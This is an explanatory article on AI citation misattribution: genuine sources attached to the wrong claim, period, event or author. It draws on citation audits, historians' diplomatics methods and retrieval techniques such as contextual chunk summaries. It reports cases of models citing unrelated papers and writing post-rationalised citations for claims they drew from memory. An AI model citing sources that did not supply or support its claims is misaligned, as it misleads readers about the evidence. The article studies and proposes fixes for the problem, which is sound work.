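# How AI systems attach genuine sources to the wrong context, and how to prevent it

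## What it means to put a genuine source in the wrong context

AI systems that answer questions from documents usually cite sources so that readers can check the answers. Misattribution occurs when a system attaches a genuine source to a claim, date, event or origin to which it does not belong. A fabricated citation, by contrast, refers to a source that does not exist. In biomedicine, at least, some current systems seldom fabricate citations but still misattribute real sources fairly often.

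A case from that field is a nearly pure example of the error. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave language models unsolved biomedical research questions and search tools, then audited the citations in their answers. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, one model reported that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had held at about 91%, and cited PMID 34407296. That number, an identifier in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, belongs to a real ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

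The efficacy figure is roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its prose. Only the link between the claim and the identifier is wrong. A human reader without medical expertise, who saw the paper's title and abstract but not the automated judges' verdicts, also marked the pairing as a mismatch. Jeong estimates that 11% to 16% of the real citations in the audit fail in this way, depending on which model judges them, while only 0.7% of all the identifiers do not lead to any source.

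### How a citing system works, and where the link can break

Most AI systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first fetch documents and then write an answer from them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly typical system of this kind in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and put the page title at the start of each chunk. For each question, a keyword search fetched 30 chunks, a second program re-ranked them, and the language model received the top five along with the question. The model wrote an answer and put numbered markers after particular words to show which chunks supported them. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and marked the name with the numbers of two chunks. In a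 commercial product, software would turn those numbers into links.

The model also learned many facts in training. It can therefore answer many questions without using the chunks, and nothing in the basic design forces it to use them.

The link between claim and source can break at every step. The search may return a page on the right subject that does not contain the answer. Cutting the page into chunks may remove the sentence that gave the year or specified which patients the study covered. The model may then make a claim stronger than the chunk supports, or add one from memory that no chunk supports. Finally, it may write a good sentence but put the wrong citation number after it. Jeong interprets the vaccine case as this last kind of failure, an error in linking rather than reasoning.

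Even a correct citation marker can mislead about how much text it covers. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about the emperor penguin in which the marker follows the single word "tallest". The claim that needs a source is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, and a document could easily contain the word without supporting the claim. A marker can also seem to cover too much. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, wrote software to extract citations from AI-written reports. Because models commonly cite a whole passage with one marker at the end, the software applies that marker to all the uncited sentences before it. A source that supports only the last sentence of a paragraph may therefore seem to support three others.

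Longer reports add more places for the link between a claim and its source to fail. Deep research systems divide the work among several models: a searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this process to the game of telephone and trace individual sentences through it. One example concerned a new United States Space Force office that coordinates work in the region between the Earth and the Moon. The searcher's summary included a commitment that the office would make sure tracking data reached NASA, allied countries and civilian users. None of the summarised pages contained this commitment. The researcher repeated it and attached the web addresses that had come with the summary. The orchestrator then wrote a milder version,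 about plans to feed tracking data into shared databases, and kept the links. Its sentence was accurate to the notes it had received, but the reader was given an invented commitment with citations to real news articles about the right office.

### Kinds of misattribution

The simplest kind is the wrong claim, where the source does not support the sentence that cites it. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted an example in a test document for *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* The sentence described a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cited a real online calculus textbook, which defines Taylor series as infinite sums. That source contradicts the claim, while the ophthalmology paper does not discuss vaccines at all, but both are wrong claims. In milder cases, the study is relevant but looked at a different population or found an effect in the opposite direction.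 An auditor who allows a verdict of "partial support" will give it to some of these.

A system can also cite a genuine source for the wrong period. A West German yearbook from 1985 correctly names Bonn as the capital, but it is not evidence of Germany's capital today, even if the system quotes it exactly.

Photographs are the clearest examples of genuine sources attached to the wrong event. For example, a news summary about this week's flood in Manila might include an unaltered picture of a flooded street taken in Jakarta several years ago. The picture is genuine, but the caption links it to the wrong flood.

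The last kind is crediting real information to the wrong author, or to a different text by the same organization. Hirsch and colleagues found a report on how central banks manage their reserves that cited a World Bank survey for the average durations of two kinds of holdings, about 10 and 27 months. The orchestrator had taken these figures from a researcher's note that credited a different World Bank file. The survey may contain the same figures, since the test compared the sentence only with the notes used to write it. But a reader who wanted to trace the numbers would start from a document that hadn't supplied them.

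These kinds overlap (the Bonn yearbook, read strictly, also fails to support a claim about today), but it helps to keep them apart because they call for different checks. Reading the cited page closely will expose the Taylor series error, but for the photograph a checker has to find out when and where it was taken.

Misattribution is also distinct from repeating a false claim that a source makes. If a web page misprints the height of a mountain, and a system copies the misprint and cites the page, the answer is wrong but the citation is sound. Wallat and colleagues likewise note that an answer can be wrong despite having proper citations. The vaccine answer was roughly correct but had a bad citation, so a fact-checker who asked only whether the 91% figure was right would have passed it. The Taylor series sentence was wrong and also had a bad citation.

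### Support and citation faithfulness

A citation to a real document has support if the source, read in context, bears out the claim. Much of the technical literature calls this citation correctness. Citation faithfulness is whether the model actually used the source in producing the claim. A citation can have either property without the other, as Wallat and colleagues show using the question of what the capital of Germany is. The examples in the table follow theirs, and the model answers "Berlin" in all four cells.

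| | The model used the source | The model did not use the source |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the claim | A passage states that Berlin is the capital. The model takes the answer from it and cites it. | The same passage is present, but the model answers from memory and cites the passage because it agrees. |
| The source does not support the claim | A passage says only that Bonn is no longer the capital. It influences the answer, and the model cites it. | A passage praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers from memory and cites the passage because the word "Berlin" appears in it. |

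Misattribution is in the bottom row. The vaccine citation belongs there too, most likely on the right, since a paper that never mentions vaccines can hardly have supplied a figure for vaccine efficacy, though Jeong's audit did not test that. The top right cell is a case of post-rationalisation, in which a model produces a claim first and then attaches a source that seems to fit.

The bottom left cell depends on how faithfulness is defined. Wallat and colleagues formally define a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) adopts essentially the same rule. Under that definition no unsupported citation can be faithful, so the Bonn passage fails. The table uses a looser definition that treats use and support as separate questions. This seems better for studying misattribution,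 because a passage that the model used and over-read needs a different fix from one it never used.

The two cells in the top row look identical to a reader, who sees the same sentence, marker and supporting passage in both, so checking the source against the claim can't tell them apart. To find out whether the model used the source, someone has to intervene in how the model produces its answer. Wallat and colleagues propose two tests that a faithful citation should pass. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer another way, such as from different evidence or its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change either. Abbas and colleagues based an experiment on the first test. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one throughout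 the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original fact must have recalled it from memory.

*ProvenAI* (2026) takes a related approach, separately scoring whether the answer is correct, whether the cited titles match the documents that ought to support it, and whether removing a document changes the answer or the citations. Removing a document is a less sensitive test than altering it. If two passages name Berlin as the capital, removing one may change nothing, even though the model drew on both.

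A reliable page that names Berlin as Germany's capital is good evidence for that claim, whether or not the model got its answer there. Abbas and colleagues hold that a passage cannot confirm a claim that the model did not draw from it, even if the two agree. That seems too strict for a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true. Faithfulness, meaning whether the answer came from the cited source, matters more when documents change. After a page is corrected, a model that answers from memory will keep giving the old answer, and may well cite the corrected page for it.

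### Why a working link is harder to catch than a dead one

A program can find a dead link without understanding anything, by requesting the address and checking the status code that the server returns. Leung and colleagues counted a link as working whenever the code was 200, the standard signal for success, without using a language model or human review. A reader who clicks on a dead link learns much the same thing from the error page. The check can still produce errors. Jeong's first pass counted temporary refusals from busy servers as missing records, and so overstated the number of fabricated citations more than tenfold. The program fixed this mechanically too, by retrying the requests.

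A status code can't show whether a page supports a sentence. Onweller and colleagues order their checks by difficulty, from whether the link works, to whether the page is on the topic, to whether it supports the specific facts. The systems they tested did much better on the first two than on the third, so failures are concentrated in the hardest check. The last two checks require a person or model to read both texts and make a judgement, which can differ between reviewers. When Leung and colleagues had six language models label 1,248 such decisions, the models failed to agree on 378, and a human had to settle the label. The models never disagreed about whether links worked. Most of the disputes (263) concerned relevance, and these arose most often when a source was on the right topic but did not match the facts.

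That pattern suggests that the vaccine example is one of the easier ones to catch, because anybody who opens the link will see an eye study. Hirsch and colleagues found a much harder one in a researcher's notes. One sentence cited a press release from the accounting firm PwC for the claim that the firm would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release confirms the $1 billion but does not contain the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article that the notes did not cite. A reader who checks will find the right company, announcement and headline figure, and may understandably look no further.

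Jeong hypothesizes that, at least in medicine, misattributed sources do more harm than invented ones because a working identifier lends a claim false authority. Jeong states that the audit did not measure reader trust, effects on patients or whether the claims were true. Wallat and colleagues cite early evidence that misleading explanations can raise people's trust in a system, but say the effect of misleading citations still needs testing. Which error does more harm would depend largely on how often readers open the links. Readers who never open them are equally exposed to both errors, while those who always do will notice a dead link but may still accept a press release that confirms only half the sentence.

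## How historians test where a document belongs

Opening a link shows a reader what a document contains, but finding out where it belongs takes more work. The reader has to learn who made it, when, for what purpose and in the course of what business. Historians do this with diplomatics, the critical study of documents. Scholars developed it to catch forgeries, so parts of it are little help when a genuine source is in the wrong place. Much of it is still useful, because exposing a forged charter requires knowing what a real one from that king, in that year, would look like.

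### The quarrel over the Saint-Denis charters

In the ancient world, a document counted as authentic if it came out of the right building, such as a temple, a treasury or a public archive. People duly began to deposit forgeries in archives, as Duranti (1989) recounts in *Diplomatics*, the first of six articles that introduced the subject to North American archivists. (A reader who trusts a figure because the link leads to a well-known website is relying on much the same rule.)

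General principles for judging old documents came out of a seventeenth-century dispute between Jesuits and Benedictines. Daniel Papebroch, an Antwerp Jesuit, worked on the *Acta Sanctorum*, a huge edition of saints' lives that tried to separate fact from legend. In 1675 he opened one of its volumes with rules for telling genuine parchments from false ones. He applied them to the diplomas of the Merovingians, the first dynasty of Frankish kings, and judged one in the name of Dagobert I to be false. According to Gallo's handbook *Diplomatics* (2024), he doubted many of the others too.

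Most of the Merovingian diplomas were in the Benedictine abbey of Saint-Denis, near Paris. Duranti considers the verdict on Dagobert's diploma a mistake that discredited all the others. The dispute also had legal stakes, since litigants of the time used old charters to claim property and privileges. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had lived at Saint-Denis, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. According to New Advent's encyclopedia article on Mabillon, he was commissioned to defend the charters and turned the defence into a general statement of method.

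Mabillon worked from about two hundred documents. He compared their ink, script, abbreviations, formulas, seals and signatures, and printed facsimiles with notes on why he thought them authentic. He argued that chanceries, the writing offices of kings and popes, worked differently in different places and periods. A charter of Dagobert should therefore resemble other documents from his chancery. A feature may be normal in a charter from 630 even if it looks odd beside one from 1200.

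This kind of comparison can become circular. Gallo criticises Mabillon's eighteenth-century successors for picking documents they already believed genuine and treating whatever they found in them as a rule. Nineteenth-century scholars had a better basis for comparison because they collected documents that one office had sent to many recipients. If charters kept in distant abbeys share the same small features, they are more likely to have a common origin than to be the work of separate forgers who happened to agree.

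Duranti's articles extended the method to modern records, arguing that a present-day university or ministry also has people with authority to act, procedures they must follow, and forms that reflect both. Duranti restricts the method to documents made or received in the course of practical activity, such as permits and contracts, because people writing privately follow rules much more loosely. Gallo prefers to reserve the traditional method for medieval documents, since modern ones often follow no standard form.

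The two also differ over content. Duranti places the study of content outside diplomatics, which establishes a document's authority from its form and how it came about. Gallo replies that a critic who finds a king's name beside an impossible date can't leave the problem to historians. Gallo's position is clearly more useful for judging citations.

### Authentic, genuine and true

Duranti distinguishes three kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic if a representative of a public authority, such as a notary, has vouched for it. It is diplomatically authentic if its makers followed the practice of the time and place given in the text, and the people competent to issue it signed it. It is historically authentic if what it reports is true.

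A document can pass any of these tests and fail the others. A papal brief that lacks the customary phrase about the fisherman's ring, the pope's seal, is diplomatically inauthentic, although it may be legally valid and accurate. If the proper office issues a certificate in the proper form but includes false information, the certificate is legally and diplomatically authentic but historically false.

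Medieval replacement charters, by contrast, were forged but contained true information. When fire or war destroyed their documents, owners often wrote new ones with the same content, because without written proof their rights in effect ceased to exist. These replacements fail the legal and diplomatic tests because their seals and signatures were counterfeit and they had small errors of form. Gallo adds that people in the early Middle Ages did not consider the practice dishonest.

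Duranti also separates "authentic" from "genuine". An authentic document has all the features that are supposed to guarantee it, while a genuine one is what it purports to be. A court sentence that bears a magistrate's signature is legally authentic, but it is genuine only if the magistrate signed it, so a perfect forgery would be authentic without being genuine. The distinction disappears in the historical sense, which concerns only whether the content is true.

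None of these tests detects misattribution. The ophthalmology paper that a model cited for vaccine efficacy may well be properly published, conventional in form and accurate about eyes. The model's error was to use it as evidence about vaccines. Gallo describes a very similar problem with stolen documents. An earlier authority, Paulius Rabikauskas, had observed that a true document does not become false when somebody steals it. Gallo suggests that he was thinking of licences and permits, and calls their use by the wrong person "a false use of a genuine document". To stop a thief with a stolen permit, a guard has to check that the permit belongs to the person holding it, not only that it is real.

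### Material, text and names

In the fifth article of the series, from 1991, Duranti sets out a fixed order for the examination. The critic starts with the physical features, moves on to the parts of the text and the persons named, and only then decides what act the document records. The order runs from the specific to the general because the critic may not yet know anything about the context.

Parchment, ink, watermarks and seals once helped critics date a document and identify its origin. They became less informative when offices began to buy the same paper from the same manufacturers. Duranti suggests that software now fills part of the role of script, since it determines the layout and may contain evidence of a document's origin. Annotations matter most in modern records. A registration number, a date of receipt, a classification code or the word "urgent" in the margin can show which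 office handled a document and at what stage. All these features are complete only in the original, and a system that reduces a scanned letter to plain text discards most of them.

The text of an official document traditionally has three sections. The opening identifies the persons, the subject and often the place and date. The middle contains the act itself, and the close contains the signatures or other validation. In the middle section, critics separate the exposition, which describes the circumstances, from the disposition, which states what the author decides or requests.

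One of Duranti's worked examples is a letter that the Piscataway Indian Nation of Maryland wrote to the central state archives in Rome in June 1980. In the exposition, the Nation recounts that a Jesuit missionary, Andrew White, had composed a catechism in the Piscataway language, and that it had reportedly turned up years later in an archive in Rome. In the disposition, the Nation asks for copies of the catechism and of White's grammar and dictionary. The letter is excellent evidence that the Nation made this request in 1980, but weak evidence that the catechism is in Rome, which the writers knew only by report. A system that retrieved only the sentence about the catechism turning up could easily cite the letter as evidence that it is in Rome.

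Names need similar care, because the person who signs a document is often not the person who issues it. In the third article, from 1990, Duranti identifies three roles that every document involves: the author, who has the authority to issue it or in whose name somebody else does so; the writer, who is responsible for the wording; and the addressee. One person may fill more than one role. Duranti applies the scheme to letters patent from Lower Canada, addressed to George Pownall and Jenkin Williams. Alured Clarke, the lieutenant-governor, signed them, and Pownall also signed, as provincial secretary, to confirm that the form was in order, but the author was George III.

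The critic therefore asks who had the authority to perform the act, in whose name they performed it, who issued the document, who chose its words and who it was addressed to. The answers can differ for the act and the document. When a lawyer draws up a contract of sale, the sale's author is the seller, but the contract's author is the lawyer.

Even when historians have identified a document's author correctly, they can infer too much from the name. Charles II is supposed to have remarked that his words were his own but his actions were his ministers'. Duranti still treats the king as the author of everything officials did in his name, although historians have found that he opposed or did not know about many of those actions. A royal order from his reign is good evidence of what the Crown commanded, but much weaker evidence of what Charles wanted.

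### Place and date

Medieval documents usually give a place as well as a date, and historians need the place to interpret the date. Gallo lists many ways of counting years. Spanish scribes counted from 38 BCE, and Byzantine scribes counted from the creation of the world, which they placed in 5508 BCE. Papal scribes counted from the pope's coronation, not his election.

A document's date may also refer to the act it records rather than to when it was written. In the nineteenth century, Julius Ficker noticed documents whose dates did not fit their places of issue. He explained the conflict by distinguishing when a ruler acted from when a clerk wrote the act down. A critic who assumed that the two always coincided might have taken such documents for forgeries.

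Suppose a Florentine document is dated "February 1340". Florence began its year on 25 March, so its 1340 ran from 25 March 1340 to 24 March 1341 in modern reckoning. The document therefore belongs to February 1341.

The document is genuine and its date is correct, but a reader who files it under February 1340 in the modern calendar has placed it a year too early. That can make an effect seem to precede its cause. Nobles plotted against Florence's government in November 1340, and a decree against them dated "February 1340" would seem to come nine months before the plot. The reader also needs to know where a document was written. Pisa, like Florence, began its year on 25 March but counted a year ahead, so "February 1340" in a Pisan document means February 1340 in the modern calendar.

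Many medieval documents contain a second clue, the indiction, which is the year's position in a fifteen-year cycle. To find it, Gallo adds 3 to the year and divides by 15, and the remainder is the indiction:

- For 1340: (1340 + 3) ÷ 15 = 89, remainder 8.
- For 1341: (1341 + 3) ÷ 15 = 89, remainder 9.

If the Florentine document also mentions the ninth indiction, that confirms 1341. Different places began the new indiction on different days between 1 September and 25 December, but nearly all had reached the ninth by February 1341. Genoa ran a year behind, so a notary there would still have written "eighth".

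People made such mistakes long before search engines. Merovingian diplomas give the year of the king's reign, which later users had to convert to a calendar year. In the proceedings of Belgium's royal historical commission for 1893, Pirenne discusses a medieval writer's conversions for documents from the abbey of Saint-Bertin. The writer equated the seventeenth year of a king's reign with 682 and, consistent with that, dated a diploma from the fourteenth year to 679.

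Both sums put the first year of the reign in 666, when no Merovingian king came to the throne. The king must be Theuderic III, whose reign began in 673, so the diploma belongs to about 686. The date written in the diploma may be correct, but the conversion was off by seven years. The agreement between the two sums did not reveal the error because both used the same wrong starting point.

### Copies, custody and companions

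The critic next asks whether the document is an original, a draft or a copy. For Duranti, an original must be the first of its kind and complete, meaning able to produce the effect its author wanted. If an employer signs a reference letter and later signs an identical replacement, the replacement has the same force but is technically a copy. Copies include authentic copies, which are officially certified, and simple copies, which reproduce only the text.

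Electronic records complicate this less than one might expect. In the last article of the series, from 1991–92, Duranti argues that the sender of an electronic message holds a draft and the recipient holds the original, because the system completes the message by adding elements during transmission. A later copy that does not capture the structure of the original is only a simple copy. The plain text that an AI system reads when citing a source is usually at best a simple copy.

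A copy also has a history, which critics call its transmission. A chancery kept registers of the documents it sent out, and these are usually faithful. A monastery that received charters might copy them into a book called a cartulary, and Gallo warns that the monastery could easily alter them for its own benefit. One diploma that Pirenne discusses survives in two versions, from two manuscripts of a cartulary. The older manuscript, from the tenth century, has disappeared, but Mabillon had printed its text in *De re diplomatica*. Anyone who quotes that version relies on the medieval copyist and Mabillon as well as the king's chancery.

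Where a document is kept can also mislead. Gallo describes a document that an Augustinian convent in Milan wrote for internal use. It is now in the State Archive of Turin because Napoleon's forces suppressed religious orders and confiscated their property. Someone who guessed its origin from its present location would get both the city and the type of institution wrong.

Finally, historians establish the archival bond, the tie between a record and the others made in the same activity. A letter refusing a building permit belongs with the application, the inspector's report and any later appeal. Gallo writes that documents must stay with their "siblings" to be understood. In the nineteenth century, archivists moved especially old or beautiful parchments from their files into special collections. Some are now "orphans" whose origin nobody can determine. A chunk in a search index has a similar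 problem unless somebody has recorded which document it came from and what surrounded it.

A researcher can also use the bond to find better evidence. In Duranti's example, a pharmaceutical company holds copies of clinical studies. The form of the copies may show that the research group has the originals, and may point to drug tests nobody had suspected.

### What changes with modern records

These methods work best on documents with fixed forms. A medieval chancery repeated the same formulas for years, so a departure from them was evidence about a document's origin. But a website can change its layout overnight, and a news report and an advertisement may share a template. The same address may also return different text later, which is one reason to record when a system collected a page. Some web documents, such as court judgments, patents and journal articles, have stable forms, so the older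 tests should transfer best to those.

Time is another problem. A critic may study one charter at length, with long experience of the chancery that issued it, while an AI research system may read dozens of pages on unrelated subjects for one report. The system could fully examine only a few of them, presumably the ones that support its most important claims.

The best evidence of how well the method works on modern records comes from two projects that MacNeil worked on and later reviewed in *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry* (2004). In the first, at the University of British Columbia in the 1990s, researchers used diplomatic theory to work out what a trustworthy electronic record must contain, but never tested their answer systematically. In the second, an international project called InterPARES 1 (1999–2002), researchers compared a model of an ideal electronic record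 with 22 working systems, including databases of student records, patents and land use.

Only 12 of the 22 systems contained anything that met the definition of a record. Many systems changed constantly, so what they held lacked a fixed form or stable content. Even the figure of 12 overstates how well the model fit, because after two rounds of case studies the researchers changed their selection criteria to favour systems that were likely to contain records. MacNeil, who chaired the group responsible, criticises it for adjusting reality to fit the model when it was supposed to do the opposite. Duranti, who directed the project, had warned archivists about the same temptation a decade earlier.

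Most of the systems that did hold records had no classification code or other explicit marker linking a record to others from the same action. Details such as the author, the addressee and the matter at hand were often implicit, and some systems did not capture them at all. MacNeil points out that such details can disappear when a record leaves the system in which it was created and used. This is probably the most important of the findings for AI citation, because retrieval routinely takes passages out of their surroundings.

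The researchers also found that they could seldom infer much about authenticity from whether a record had a particular formal feature unless they knew the institution and its procedures. MacNeil concludes that diplomatics offers a rigorous concept of a record but a limited account of context. Researchers could use the model to identify what seemed to be missing from an unfamiliar system, but not to recognise a new way of keeping records. MacNeil recommends starting again from observation, as Mabillon did with his two hundred documents.

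### What archivists say about AI

To archivists, provenance means more than tracing one file back to its source, which may be enough for an engineer. Archivists also want to keep together everything that the same person or office produced, because each item helps to explain the others.

The fifth phase of the InterPARES project, InterPARES Trust AI, tries to bring such ideas into AI development and to find uses for AI in archives. It runs from 2021 to 2026 and has 101 partner organisations in 42 countries. Duranti (2025) explained in a May 2025 talk, *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, that the project's members first had to learn one another's vocabulary. To an archivist, data are the smallest meaningful units of information in a record, while AI specialists use the word for any organised information, factual or not. A percentage in a press release is data in both senses, but only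 the archivist defines it as part of the press release.

The project recommends that organisations keep paradata, its term for information about the procedures and tools that produced or processed something, and about the people who used them. Metadata, by contrast, describe a record so that others can find and analyse it. Paradata for an AI system would include the model's version, training data and logs, as well as the organisation's policies and staff training. Duranti emphasises preserving the links between intermediate steps and final decisions more than preserving the individual outputs.

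For a cited answer, this would mean keeping the search queries, the retrieved passages and any summaries with the final text. An investigator could then trace the invented commitment about Space Force tracking data to a searcher's summary. But Duranti presents paradata as a way to make archives accountable for their use of AI, not as a tested remedy for bad citations.

Duranti's view of authorship has changed less than the technology. In the 1990 article, she rejected the idea of giving software designers part of the credit for electronic records, remarking that WordPerfect is not the author of a letter typed in it. In the 2025 talk, she likewise holds that AI systems are not the responsible authors of their actions unless legislation makes them legal persons. She concedes that their growing autonomy makes it harder to regard them as just tools, and leaves open who should answer for what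 they do.

### Questions for a citing system

A person or a program can still use the historians' tests as a checklist, and researchers can build tests for models from them. The table gives a question for each of the historians' tests. The vaccine citation most clearly fails the one in the last row, which comes from Gallo's example of the misused permit.

| What the critic examines | Question for a citing system | An error that the question could catch |
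|---|---|---|
| Material and script | Is this the kind of document that the claim assumes? | The system cites a draft bill as if it were law. |
| Parts of the text | Does the passage give the document's own decision or finding, or does it report background or somebody else's view? | The system cites the Piscataway letter as proof that the catechism is in Rome. |
| Persons | Who issued the document, in whose name, and does the sentence credit them? | The system credits the king's letters patent to the official who signed them. |
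| Place and date | Where and when did somebody make it, by which calendar, and what period does it describe? | The system places the Florentine document in February 1340. |
| Original or copy | Is this the first complete version, a draft or a later copy, and what has the copy lost? | The system quotes a figure from extracted text that has lost the note limiting it to one region. |
| Transmission | Who copied, summarised or edited the text before it reached the answer? | The system cites news articles for a commitment that only a summary contained. |
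| Archival bond | Which other documents belong to the same affair, and does any of them correct or replace this one? | The system cites a judgment that a higher court has since reversed. |
| Use | Does this document, in context, bear on this particular claim? | The system cites a study of eyes for the efficacy of a vaccine. |

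## How retrieval returns the wrong document or strips its context

Answering many of the historians' questions requires information that a retrieval system discards before it passes text to the language model. A chunk from the middle of a contract usually lacks the title, parties and date given on the first page. If the search returns the same clause from somebody else's contract, the model may be unable to tell the two apart.

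### From document to vector

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. A program cuts each document into chunks of up to a few hundred tokens. An embedding model, a neural network trained to represent meaning, then turns each chunk into a vector, typically a list of about a thousand numbers. Texts on similar subjects should get similar vectors.

When a user asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the k chunks whose vectors are most similar. Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, give the usual measure, cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector c:

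similarity = (q · c) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions affect the score. Suppose each vector had two numbers and the question was at (3, 4). A chunk at (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while a chunk at (5, 0) would score 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60 and rank lower.

Many systems also run a keyword search, usually with BM25, a formula that scores chunks higher when they share rare words with the question. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering post from 2024, gives the example of a user asking about "Error code TS-999". An embedding model may return passages about error codes in general, but BM25 looks for that exact string. Some systems then add a reranker, a slower model that scores each candidate chunk against the question and reorders the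 list.

Splitting documents into chunks does the most obvious damage. In Anthropic's main example, a chunk from a company filing reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter," but doesn't identify the company or the quarter. Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026), in *StrucChunk*, describe a similar loss in India's Code of Criminal Procedure. A length limit split Section 167 between its first two subsections, so one chunk began at paragraph (a) with no section number. When they asked about detention under that paragraph, the search did not return that chunk in the top five results.

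Two chunks that differ only in a name or a year share nearly all their words, so the embedding model is likely to give them similar vectors. If the name was on another page, the chunks may be identical, and then their vectors are too.

Ranking loses information too. Unless a developer sets a minimum score, the system returns k chunks, however poorly they match the query. It also scores each chunk separately, so five chunks that look like one body of evidence can come from five different contracts.

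### Measuring the wrong document

In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) named this failure document-level retrieval mismatch. They measure it as the share of the top k chunks that do not come from the document containing the answer.

Suppose a database holds two non-disclosure agreements written from the same template, one for a company called Alder and one for Birch. Only the opening paragraph names the company. A user asks whether Alder's agreement lets the recipient independently develop similar information, and the system returns five chunks:

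| Rank | Contract | What the chunk contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birch | The exception for independently developed information |
| 2 | Alder | The same exception, word for word |
| 3 | Alder | The opening paragraph, which names Alder |
| 4 | Birch | The opening paragraph, which names Birch |
| 5 | Birch | The recipient's duty to keep information secret |

Three of the five chunks come from Birch's contract, so the mismatch is 60%. The first two chunks have the same words and therefore the same score, so their order is arbitrary. A model that relies on the first will give the right answer but cite the wrong contract. If Alder had negotiated a change to that clause, the answer would be wrong too.

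The mismatch rate can overstate or understate retrieval failure. Here the model receives the right clause even though the rate is 60%. If all five chunks came from Alder's contract but missed the exception, the rate would be 0%. A large k also inflates the rate. If a contract yields only 20 chunks, at least 44 of the top 64 (69%) must come from other documents, however good the search is. Mismatch rates are therefore comparable only at the same k and on similar collections.

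### A summary on every chunk

Reuter and colleagues measured mismatch on LegalBench-RAG, a benchmark that pairs questions with the exact passages that answer them. Its documents are non-disclosure agreements, privacy policies, merger agreements and other contracts. The baseline system split them into 500-character chunks, breaking at natural boundaries where possible, and ranked the chunks by cosine similarity.

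For the non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong document, out of a pool of 362. The legal experts on the team suspected that the cause was the standard wording of such agreements, which often differ only in a few details such as the parties.

The proposed remedy, summary-augmented chunking, uses a language model to write a summary of about 150 characters for each document, then adds it to the start of every chunk from that document before embedding. This takes one model call per document and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. The method roughly halved the mismatch rate and improved both precision (the share of retrieved text that was relevant) and recall (the share of relevant text that the system retrieved).

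Retrieval still drew 19% of its chunks from the wrong document and had a recall of only 42%, averaged over seven values of k from 1 to 64. With 800-character chunks, the share from the wrong document rose to 35%, perhaps because the summary then made up less of the text being embedded.

Two legal scholars also helped write a more detailed prompt for the model to use when summarizing non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies. These summaries were meant to include whatever would distinguish one document from others of its type, such as the parties, duration and governing law. The generic summaries gave higher precision and recall in most settings, though the team had expected the more detailed prompt to work better.

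The expert-guided summary failed on one question about an agreement with a company called Evelozcity. The baseline returned the heading of a different company's agreement. With the generic summary, the top chunk was the right exception from the right contract. With the expert-guided summary, the system found the right contract but returned its opening boilerplate, which was useless for the question.

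Reuter and colleagues suggest that the expert-guided summaries may fit too narrow a range of questions or contain more detail than a small embedding model can handle. They also suggest that a strong summary may outweigh the text of the chunk itself. They tested none of these explanations, though the last fits the Evelozcity case well.

Keyword search involved a similar trade-off. Giving BM25 three quarters of the weight lowered the mismatch rate from 19.3% to 18.2% but cut recall from 42% to 37%. Names in the summaries helped identify the right document, but the clause that answered a question often used different words from the question.

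The study covers only English documents, mostly from common-law countries. It also tests only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many wrong citations the summaries would prevent.

Anthropic had tried adding generic document summaries a year earlier and reported "very limited gains". The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested codebases, fiction and scientific papers, and counted how often the search missed relevant material. A summary should matter much more when hundreds of contracts share the same clauses.

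### Context written for each chunk

In Anthropic's method, contextual retrieval, a language model reads the whole document along with each chunk and writes a separate note of 50 to 100 tokens explaining where that chunk fits. The note for the revenue sentence includes the company, ACME Corp, and the period, the second quarter of 2023. The system then adds the note and chunk together to both the vector index and the keyword index.

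In Anthropic's tests, including the notes in the vector index reduced the share of relevant material missing from the top 20 chunks from 5.7% to 3.7%. Adding a keyword index that also used the notes reduced it to 2.9%, and adding a reranker reduced it to 1.9%.

Later tests by others have been less favourable. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, added such notes to fixed-size chunks of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. These chunks did worse than chunks that followed section boundaries and had no notes. When the notes counted towards a 512-token budget, the chunks with notes also did worse than plain fixed-size chunks, because the notes took up space that evidence could have filled.

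In *Upgrade the Retriever First*, Mangla (2026) compared contextual retrieval with a cheaper model call that adds a title, a summary, keywords and likely questions to each chunk without seeing the whole document. The two performed about equally, although contextual retrieval sent 5.8 to 8.7 times as many input tokens. With a stronger embedding model or a reranker, the cheaper call had no detectable benefit over a free prefix of section headings. But Mangla searched within single papers or small sets of software documentation, so the results don't settle whether added notes help to tell documents apart in a large collection, the case that matters most for misattribution.

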